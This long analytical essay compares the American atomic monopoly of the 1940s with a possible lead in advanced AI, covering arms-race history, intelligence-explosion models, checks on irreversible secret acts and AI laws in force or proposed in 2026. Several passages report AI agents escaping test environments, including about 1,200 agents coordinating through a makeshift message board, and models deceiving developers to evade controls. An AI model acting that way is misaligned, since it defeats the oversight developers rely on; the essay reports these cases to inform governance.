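| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Leslie Groves, director of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960–65, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
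| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

President Truman thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement, according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*.

Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that people with access to more secrets tended to give longer estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb. Groves, unlike most of the scientists, knew that the Americans and their allies controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet industry. But uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it, and Stalin could devote labour and materials to the Soviet bomb project while his people went without. Groves knew more than anyone about the Soviet spies in his own project, yet he seems to have left them out of his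 estimates.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the CIA's forecasts became more precise and less accurate over time. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. So much calcium of that purity could only be for extracting uranium metal, and it implied far more uranium than the CIA thought the Soviets had. The analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys instead. On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, they repeated that mid-1953 was the most likely date. The National Security Archive found that they gave the same estimate again about three weeks after the test, three days before Truman announced it.

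This record weakens the argument that officials should judge such matters alone because they know more, though it does not show that outsiders judge them well, since outsiders' estimates were also too long. Gordin thinks the physicists came closer partly by luck, because the industrial obstacles that worried Groves did slow the Soviets down.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its monopoly, on conditions. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, proposed an international authority that would own the facilities and materials needed to make atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change was to add "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no country could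 veto.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. The Americans would not give up their bombs until controls were working, and the Soviets would not accept controls that they could not veto. On 30 December a UN commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and within weeks it had failed.

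Stalin's own project was well under way by then. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides privately that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. A rival that expects to catch up has little reason to accept an offer to share the leader's advantage.

Americans could follow this part of the policy because Acheson's report was public. They knew much less about another way of keeping the monopoly, which was to destroy the Soviet project by force.

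### Why the United States did not attack

Gentile (2000) shows in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that the idea of preventive war reached the top of the armed forces. In December 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States prepare to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs bracketed the paragraphs containing this recommendation so that Truman would consider them carefully, and acknowledged that the choice was political and therefore his. Congress would also have had to pass a law redefining aggression and making it the president's duty to order an atomic strike against an enemy preparing to attack. Truman later wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace".

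The argument for preventive war came back after the Soviet test. TIME's *Background For War* described it in 1950: American superiority would never again be as great, so there was no reason to wait until the Russians had a couple of hundred bombs. That August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, spoke publicly of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Shortly afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post.

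The government's reasons for refusing are in *NSC 68*, a National Security Council policy paper of April 1950 that stayed secret until 1975. *NSC 68* predicted that an atomic attack would badly hurt the Soviet Union without making it surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans" and would make a stable peace harder to build afterwards. It added that the United States was not prepared even to threaten the Soviet Union with its atomic superiority to get acceptable agreements.

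For most of the monopoly the arsenal was also very small. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in mid-1948. Officials guarded the number so closely that Truman did not formally learn it until April 1947. The Harmon Report, a 1949 military study, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not break the people's will to fight, and might strengthen it.

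Weakness alone cannot explain why the United States did not start a preventive war against the Soviet Union. By 1950 it had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps five, but Truman's government still refused to attack. Advocates of preventive war needed an elected president's approval and failed to get it.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test set off a debate about the hydrogen bomb, which fuses light atoms instead of only splitting heavy ones and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb used on Hiroshima. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build one. Six of them warned that it might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States first to invite other countries to renounce it.

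Hardly anyone outside the government knew about this debate until November 1949, when a senator revealed it on television while complaining that scientists talked too much. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three main advisers on the question for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. He announced the decision the same day, but the scientists' report stayed secret until the 1970s.

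The case for Truman's decision is strong. Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and American restraint might have let them build it first. Truman announced the decision almost three years before the first test, so Congress and the voters had time to object, though without the best arguments against it.

In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the Second World War, urged officials to delay the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test until after the presidential election on 4 November. He thought it wrong to present a new president with a completed test for which they would then be responsible. He also hoped that the United States and the Soviet Union might still agree not to test such weapons. The test went ahead on 1 November.

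The new lead was short. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear weapon only nine months later, in August 1953, according to the CIA history quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. That device used a more limited design, and the Soviets did not test a true equivalent until November 1955. The lead lasted nine months or three years, depending on what counts as catching up.

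### Why the atomic lead was temporary

From August 1945, Soviet scientists knew for certain that an atomic bomb would work, something the Americans had spent years and two billion dollars finding out. Spies gave the Soviets the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which they copied. Ord (2022) treats this espionage as a dramatic success, and historians often estimate that it saved the Soviets a year or two. The Soviets also found enough uranium of their own, and the United States never used its head start to stop them.

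The Americans kept a lead in numbers for much longer. Early policy aimed to lock in that advantage by building more bombs, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), but much of the gap had disappeared by the early 1960s. TIME had already written in August 1945 that producing more bombs than anyone else was meaningless if 500 would be as decisive as 50,000. The Soviet Union needed only enough bombs to destroy American cities, and once it had them, the rest of the American lead was worth much less.

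A lead would therefore last only if it were in something that rivals could not copy or steal and that kept its value as they improved, or if the leader used it to stop them from catching up.

### The argument that AI would be different

The atomic monopoly never amounted to a *decisive strategic advantage*, the term writers on AI use for a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals and keep that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of writers who expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain such an advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, thought a lead of only months might be enough.

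The argument starts with recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, describe this feedback in detail in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of these researchers.

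Whether progress would then accelerate depends on a quantity called r, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research put into it doubles. If r is below 1, new ideas become harder to find faster than the extra researchers can find them, and progress fades. If r is above 1, progress speeds up. In a simple version of the model, each doubling in quality raises the pace of progress by a factor of

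2^(1 − 1/r)

Estimates from past AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9, so each doubling would make progress 12 to 39 per cent faster. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, Chan and colleagues estimate that progress would be ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

They qualify the phrase "nothing else". Researchers need computing power for experiments, and if those experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce such an explosion. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and some research tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time.

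Faster progress does not by itself put a leader further ahead in time, because rivals may speed up too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a toy example with two economies on the same accelerating path, one of them a year ahead. The leader's size at year t is e^((t+1)²) and the follower's is e^(t²). After one year the leader is about 20 times as large, and after two years about 150 times. But the follower still reaches every size exactly one year after the leader. The advantage becomes permanent only if the leader can do something decisive in that year.

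A leader in AI might use it to design weapons. Amadori and colleagues list possibilities raised by supporters of the argument, including missile defences that stop a nuclear attack, drone swarms, and cyberattacks that disable a rival's forces before they can respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit into a large aircraft hangar. A leader might also gain a lasting position without fighting, by being the first to claim scarce minerals, energy sites or resources in space.

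### How AI could hold a lead in place

Past empires declined partly because soldiers changed sides, heirs had different aims and officials stopped believing in the cause. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could remove some of these causes. A government could store a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its soldiers and officials with fresh copies. Better surveillance and lie detection could find opponents before they organise. Two states could also have AI systems enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both came to regret it.

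Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note labelled as work in progress, describes how a lead in AI could end in world government. The first project to build AGI has to decide whom its systems obey, and the obvious answer is the project's own governing board. If those systems quickly lead to superintelligence, the board could disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. It would then be a world government in practice, whether or not its members had planned this, and nobody could force them to give the power back, though they could choose to.

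Forethought argues that a lead could become permanent only if the acceleration were very fast, lasted a long time and stayed inside one project, and if other states failed to check it quickly. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could take it over first. A single government would be harder to stop, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts that the chip industry needs.

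Each step of the argument assumes something that nobody has yet shown:

| Step | Evidence so far | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research greatly speeds up AI progress | Some historical data, and growing automation inside AI companies | Computing power, data and slow experiments do not hold it back |
| The leader pulls away | Toy models | Rivals cannot copy, steal or buy the same advances |
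| The lead becomes military superiority | Recent progress in hacking | The leader can build new weapons in time and prevent nuclear retaliation |
| AI systems keep the result in place | None | The systems stay loyal through many generations |

If each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 41 per cent chance of holding. At 50 per cent each, the chance would be about 6 per cent. Nobody knows the right numbers, but even 6 per cent would be high for an outcome no later election could reverse.

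The assumption about loyalty deserves more doubt than it usually gets. Chan and colleagues write that in one of the escapes from test environments that OpenAI reported, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board. A developer that cannot keep its agents inside a test is far from being able to build an army that stays loyal for centuries. If control fails completely, the lead may still be permanent, but AI systems would hold it instead of any human.

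### How far ahead the leaders are now

The current lead in AI looks fairly small by one measure and large by another. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But the estimate excludes anything the leading companies have not released.

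The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has about one fourteenth the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. These are single sites, so the figure does not compare the two countries as a whole.

Better algorithms can make up for missing computers. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, meaning that the same result takes a sixth of the computing power a year later. A rival with one fourteenth of the leader's computing power can therefore reach today's frontier once algorithms are 14 times as efficient. That takes t years, where

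6^t = 14, so t = ln 14 / ln 6 ≈ 1.47

or about 18 months. By then, however, the leader has used the same better algorithms on 14 times as many computers, so it is still 18 months ahead. The lead lasts for as long as these conditions do, and it neither grows nor shrinks.

Small changes in the conditions make a large difference:

| What happens each year | Leader's advantage after three years |
|---|---|
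| Both sides improve their algorithms sixfold | 14 times |
| The leader improves sixfold, the rival only fourfold | About 47 times |
| Both improve sixfold, and the rival's share of computing power doubles relative to the leader's | Less than 2 times |

A leader that keeps its best algorithms secret, or uses AI to find better ones than its rivals can, will move towards the second row. Publication, spying and chip factories push towards the other two rows. If progress is sixfold a year, a four-month lag amounts to an advantage of only about 1.8 times. This suggests that followers copy a great deal, or that the computing power behind individual models differs less than the capacity of the largest data centres.

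Theft could close the gap faster than it did in the 1940s. Soviet spies stole a bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to build an industry to use it. Someone who steals a finished AI model needs only enough computers to run it. The thief would fall behind again as the leader improved, unless the stolen model was good enough to do research itself.

As with the bomb, a rival in AI may not need to match the leader. If a certain level of AI is enough to defend a country's networks and submarines, a rival is safe once it reaches that level, even if the leader is 18 months ahead. So a constant lead is worth most if the leader can disarm everyone else within those 18 months.

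### What would stand in the leader's way

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to making a strategic lead permanent. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, because the leader would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could accept. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads that can reach the leader, and the leader has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all of them is only about 5 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one gets through.

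But the outcomes might not be independent, since a cyberattack on the rival's command system could disable every warhead at once. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI could make it much easier to find missiles and submarines. States cannot repair such a weakness quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. If AI makes it possible to track submarines before then, there may be no time to design another kind.

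The leader also has to build things. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the usual lead time for a power station or an advanced factory at one to three years, and the fastest car factory they mention took ten months. In their example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and use three quarters of their capacity to do so, which doubles the number of factories about every two and a half years. They think much faster growth is possible later. But a missile shield that covers a continent would take long enough to build that rivals would notice it before it was finished. Cyberweapons matter so much to the argument because they need no factories.

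Rivals could also attack the leader's data centres. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which no major power tries to dominate the world with AI because each knows that others would sabotage the attempt. Data centres are large, fragile and easy to find, which makes the proposal more plausible. But sabotage only works if rivals discover the attempt in time. Like voters, they might not learn about a secret project until it has passed the decisive point.

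Together, these obstacles make a permanent lead less likely than its supporters suggest, but not so unlikely that it can be ignored. Most of the obstacles need time to work, and a fast enough acceleration would leave too little time.

### What rivals may do if they think a lead is permanent

A lead can cause a war even if it would never have become permanent. Patell and Guest argue that if other governments believe the United States is about to gain the power to threaten their survival, they may attack first. In the late 1940s the United States held the lead and considered a preventive war to keep it. With AI, the countries that are behind are under more pressure to attack, because they may expect never to have another chance.

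A rival would have to believe three things before it risked war: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that Washington would use it against them. Suppose a government puts these chances at 30, 50 and 20 per cent, which multiply to a 3 per cent chance of disaster. If it would go to war only above 10 per cent, it waits. If it becomes certain of the first two, the chance rises to 20 per cent and it attacks, although American intentions have not changed.

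This gives the leader a respectable reason for secrecy. The Soviet Union did not announce its first atomic test, partly because it feared an American attack before it had a stockpile. A government with a large lead in AI might likewise protect its citizens by hiding that lead. But the secrecy would also keep voters from knowing what their country was about to become, and it would work badly against rivals who already suspected something. Patell and Guest point out that to reassure a rival, the United States would have to show that it has no powerful AI systems the rival does not know about, which is very hard to do while it keeps some systems secret.

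Promises are hard to believe as well. A government that meant to dominate others would make the same friendly gestures as one that did not, since both want to avoid an attack while they are vulnerable. Intentions can also change, because power changes people or because new people take office. This is a particular difficulty for democracies, because the elections that let voters correct a decision by replacing a reckless government with a careful one also let them do the reverse, and foreign governments know it.

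Aschenbrenner hoped that a clear American lead would convince China it could not win, and that China would then accept limits on AI in exchange for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. The Baruch Plan was a similar offer, and it failed partly because the Soviets expected to catch up. Aschenbrenner's bargain avoids that problem only if China is convinced it cannot catch up, but that belief would also give China its strongest reason to attack.

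### Who could still change course

A permanent lead over other countries need not end democracy in the country that has it. Throughout the atomic monopoly, Americans could elect a different president, Congress could refuse to pay for more bombs, and Truman could overrule his generals. If the monopoly had lasted fifty years, voters could still have decided at each election what to do with it. Many supporters of an American lead in AI have something like this in mind, and they reasonably add that a permanent lead for a dictatorship would be much worse.

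The same AI systems could be used against rivals abroad and opponents at home. Amadori and colleagues note that a country that wins an AI race may not stay stable internally. Chan and colleagues write that checks between companies, states and branches of government work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

While the most advanced systems belong to a company, its executives, board and staff can change the project's course, and so can the government, which has soldiers and courts that the company lacks. If the government takes the project over, the decision moves to the president and the members of Congress who know about it, who may be few. Patell and Guest point out that the secretary of defence can restrict reports on the most sensitive weapons programmes to a handful of committee leaders and senior staff. The president can delay telling Congress about a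 covert action, or tell only eight members and keep the others uninformed indefinitely. A strike by AI systems might not count as a war under some proposed laws, which apply only to operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week.

If loyal AI systems took over the work of soldiers and officials, the list would shrink to the people who can change the systems' instructions. A later president might be among them, but voters could influence the outcome only if those people allowed an election and accepted the result.

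Developers could try to avoid this by building AI that protects elections and refuses any order to undermine them, even from its owners. To be reliable, it would also have to refuse later changes to that rule. If its makers had made a mistake in defining a fair election or a lawful government, that mistake could then be as permanent as a dictatorship.

Forethought suggests a temporary arrangement instead. A coalition of democracies would run the first AGI project under rules that expire after some years. The countries that founded the satellite organisation Intelsat started with temporary rules of this kind. Several governments would have to agree before anyone could misuse the project, which is an improvement on control by one president or one chief executive. But an expiry date gives members only the legal power to change the arrangement. If the members who wanted to keep it also controlled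 the AI systems when the date came, the others would have no practical way to end it.

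## Checks that work before an irreversible act

If nobody can undo an act, a democracy has to control it beforehand. A *prior check* is something officials must obtain before they act, such as a vote, a warrant or a second signature. Such checks take time and let more people into the secret, so anyone who proposes one has to show that it is worth the delay and the risk of a leak.

### What waiting is worth

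Economists worked out part of the answer while studying whether to develop or preserve wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that when the land's future value is uncertain, preserving it is worth more than an ordinary calculation suggests, because it keeps both choices open until the owner learns more. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

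An ordinary calculation replaces each uncertain benefit with its average and picks the option with the highest average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts did this, himself included. Someone who can learn the truth first and then choose will do at least as well on average:

value of waiting = E[max(act, refrain)] − max(E[act], E[refrain])

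E is the expected value. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the best average available to someone who chooses now. The difference is never negative and does not depend on any dislike of risk.

Suppose a secret act has a 0.7 probability of producing a gain of 100 and a 0.3 probability of producing a loss of 150, while refraining produces neither. A review reveals which outcome to expect, but reduces the payoff by 10.

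| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 | 25 |
| Review first, and act only if the result is good | 0.7 × 100 − 10 | 60 |
| Act now, when a mistake can be undone for a total loss of 20 | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 | 64 |

The review prevents an expected loss of 45 (0.3 × 150) and costs 10, so it adds 35. If the opportunity vanishes during the review with probability v, reviewing first is worth 70 × (1 − v) − 10. This is better than acting at once if v is below one half.

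If officials can undo a mistake for a total loss of 20, acting at once is better than waiting for the review, even though the odds and the prize are the same. Democracies are therefore right to let officials do most of their work without prior review and correct them later, but this habit leads to large losses when a mistake is permanent.

Real reviewers also make mistakes. If they reach the right verdict with probability a, the review is worth 70a − 45(1 − a) − 10, and they have to be right about 70 per cent of the time to justify the review. Reviewers who approve everything are worse than none, because they reduce the value to 15 and give the official someone to share the blame with.

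The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains two further limits of waiting. Waiting gains nothing if the missing facts will not come out in the meantime, so a group that spends an extra month in internal discussion may learn very little. The gain can also be small. A study of Costa Rican forests found that the value of waiting justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

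### Checks that can operate in secret

A prior check can be secret, but it needs somebody outside the group that wants to act who hears of the plan in time, understands it and can stop it. Few existing checks meet all these conditions.

American presidents must sign a written order, called a finding, before a covert action. They must normally report it to the intelligence committees of Congress before the operation begins, though in exceptional cases they may tell only eight congressional leaders. This requirement to inform Congress sometimes works as a check. In 2004 TIME reported that the White House had backed away from a secret plan to help its preferred candidates in Iraq's coming election, after objections from members of Congress including House Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi.

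But notice to Congress can come late or not at all. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a finding for arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. Congress learned of the sales ten months later from press reports that began with a Lebanese magazine. It tightened the law in 1991 but still allowed presidents some delay.

Legislators who learn of a secret decision in time cannot veto it. The White House briefed Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, about George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping. In July 2003 Rockefeller wrote by hand to Vice-President Cheney that he could not properly evaluate the programme because the secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. The wiretapping continued. Rockefeller kept a copy of the letter in a safe and released it only after the *New York Times* had exposed the programme.

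A court can refuse to approve a secret act before it happens. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, meets in secret to consider warrants for national security surveillance. It approved nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012 and turned down 11. Its presiding judge pointed out in 2013 that these totals don't show how much bargaining took place, and that about a quarter of applications over three months had changed substantially after the judges examined them. Officials probably also leave their worst ideas out of applications because they expect a judge to read them.

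However, the judges usually hear only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four applications. A president can also avoid the court, as Bush did in 2001.

Requiring two people to agree is quicker than going to court, and it may once have prevented a nuclear attack. On 27 October 1962, American ships were dropping practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine near Cuba surface. One officer later said that the captain had lost contact with Moscow and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped talk him out of firing it. Other crew members remembered a less dramatic scene.

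Requiring a second official's approval is a much weaker check if the first official can replace the second. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused and lost his post, and the next official in line carried out the order that evening.

Britain has a better check on its most intrusive surveillance warrants. Under a 2016 law, a minister's decision to issue one takes effect only if a senior judge approves it, and the minister cannot dismiss the judge. Judges rarely refuse, and they consider whether the warrant is lawful and proportionate, not whether it is wise. In an emergency the minister can act without prior approval, but a judge must review the decision within three working days. Later review works for a wiretap, which the judge can stop, but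 not for an air strike, which cannot be undone.

A compulsory wait can help even when nobody has a veto. Congress gets 15 or 30 days' notice of most large American arms sales, depending on the buyer. Before that, the State Department shows planned sales in confidence to the leaders of two committees. Congress has never stopped a sale by passing a resolution against it, but it has won changes. In 1986, for example, Reagan removed Stinger missiles from a sale to Saudi Arabia to save the rest of it. An exception for emergencies weakens this check. In May 2019 the Trump administration used it to skip the wait for 22 sales worth about 8 billion dollars, and Trump then vetoed the resolutions Congress passed against them.

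Officials can also start with steps they can reverse. When American spy planes found Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike. After six days of secret discussion he chose a naval blockade, which he could tighten or lift. The Americans thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, but there were more than 40,000, and they already had short-range nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara learned about those weapons only thirty years later. Kennedy could not have undone an air strike, and he would have ordered it on badly mistaken information.

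Proceeding in steps is risky because each step can commit the country to the next, as happened when Theodore Roosevelt sent out a fleet that was only half funded. This approach works best when officials need new approval before the last step. Congressional leaders agreed to fund the atomic bomb in 1944, but nobody asked them again before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Expiry dates force legislators to decide again whether a programme should continue. Supporters then need a majority to renew the power, whereas a president's war continues unless opponents find enough votes to stop it. Congress let the provision that the government used to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk expire on 1 June 2015, and the next day it passed a law that ended bulk collection.

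Congress had renewed the same provision in 2006, 2010 and 2011, though many members did not know about the bulk collection. In 2011 the Justice Department wrote an explanation for all members, but the House intelligence committee did not pass it on to other representatives, though it offered briefings. An expiry date gives legislators a chance to refuse renewal, but they also need to know what they are renewing. It cannot check an act that is over in a day.

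### Debating which secrets to allow

All of these arrangements require citizens to trust a few people whose work they cannot see. Citizens would have some control if they could approve secrecy in general terms, as Gutmann and Thompson suggest. Officials would disclose what kinds of secrets they keep, but not the contents, so that citizens could debate whether to allow them. Thompson called this "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy".

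Voters do not need to know the names of undercover agents to decide whether the police should have any, which judge must approve them and when their files should become public. A public rule of this kind can include the courts, delays and expiry dates described above. Thompson accepted that citizens might sometimes know too little for their approval to count.

Mokrosinska objects that no such debate can authorise secrecy on the ground that it is *necessary*, because no rule can specify in advance what will be necessary. Her example of how easily officials stretch such powers is France's use of emergency powers after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015. Within weeks, the police were also using them to search the homes of climate activists and put some of them under house arrest during a UN summit. She adds that many emergency laws set out procedures in detail but barely define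 an emergency, which leaves that judgement to the executive. Judges tend to defer to the executive in a crisis.

The objection is convincing against a rule that allows secrecy "when necessary", but less so against one that requires a judge's signature for a named kind of act, however urgent the official thinks it is. Such a rule does not have to define necessity, and the act gets its authority from an independent judge's approval. Mokrosinska's argument is compatible with this. The rule still fails if the judge always defers to the official.

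Neither version works for a deep secret, one whose existence outsiders do not suspect. Pozen cites Gutmann and Thompson's observation that citizens can at least challenge the keepers of a shallow secret, but are entirely at the mercy of those who keep a deep one. People can debate only the kinds of secret they can name, and hardly any Americans in 1940 would have thought to ask about an atomic bomb.

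A law can be public while the government's interpretation of it is a deep secret. Anyone could read the provision behind the bulk collection of telephone records, but the secret court had accepted a much broader reading than most people would have guessed. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who knew of this reading but could not reveal it, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government interpreted the law. His warning made the secret shallower by revealing that it existed, but not what it was. The public learned what he meant two years later from documents that Edward Snowden leaked.

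Pozen thinks reforms inside the executive branch can also make secrets much less deep. For example, a government could require lawyers and inspectors from other departments to review every secret programme, so that no office decides alone what outsiders may suspect. These reviewers could object before the act, though the review would not give citizens a say.

### What AI laws require, and when

For advanced AI, it matters a great deal whether a check comes before a company starts using a model itself or only before it releases the model, because a company can use an unreleased model to hack, design weapons or build a more powerful successor. Rules that begin at public release would leave much of what could make a lead permanent uncovered.

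| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Earliest outside check | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Notice to the European Commission when a model passes a computing threshold | The Commission, at least once the model is on the market |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety plans and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Nobody outside the company |
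| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Evaluation by independent organisations | The US Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Approval before release | The US Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government tests before internal use | The US Commerce Department |

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can inspect a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 training operations, which can happen long before release.

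However, the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In October The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought this exemption covered the tests from which AI agents of Anthropic and OpenAI had escaped. But under other passages, developers of the most capable models are expected to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers those tests. The Commission's planned investigations may help to settle this. The Act also excludes systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the secret state actions that are hardest to undo.

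CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that governments disagree about definitions and scope. In Europe, for example, the meaning of "research" may determine whether a regulator can act before a model is on sale.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state a closer view inside the companies but less power over them. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, lists the law's main duties for the largest developers. They must publish their safety protocols, report the most serious incidents, and explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of their assessments, normally every three months. At METR's latest pace, AI time horizons nearly double in that time.

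The state cannot forbid internal use on the basis of such a summary. An earlier California bill would have banned companies from using or releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Incident reports under SB 53 mostly come after harm has occurred. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft from June and finds that the draft, unlike the state laws, does not require actual harm before an event counts as a critical safety incident. However, the state laws also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls.

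The law's whistleblower protections can work earlier, since an employee may report a catastrophic danger that has not yet caused harm. But they mainly cover staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who happened to find a secret loyalty in a model might have to rely on other laws.

### Three proposals in Congress

The US government has some checks on AI models before release, but they depend on executive power and developers' agreement. Roll Call reported an executive order that set up voluntary cyber reviews of advanced models, and the administration has since privately blocked or pulled back several. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They compare three proposals that would put more of these checks into law. Each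 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had already supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the administration now does. A published law would improve on private requests because voters could debate the rule even when they could not see the evidence about a particular model.

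The FRONTIER Act has changed since July, when it covered the development as well as the deployment of AI (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* called that version "a visibility bill at heart", with reports, audits and an emergency power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a developer given an emergency order could demand a quick hearing, at which the commerce secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Congress would receive every order, and violations could cost up to 10 million dollars a day. The revised bill lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

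Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly require an outside check before a company uses a new model itself. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external deployment. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had asked the Senate in September for examinations at both points. The draft would also let the government limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could be used to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders, though this has the same weaknesses as any other penalty imposed after the event.

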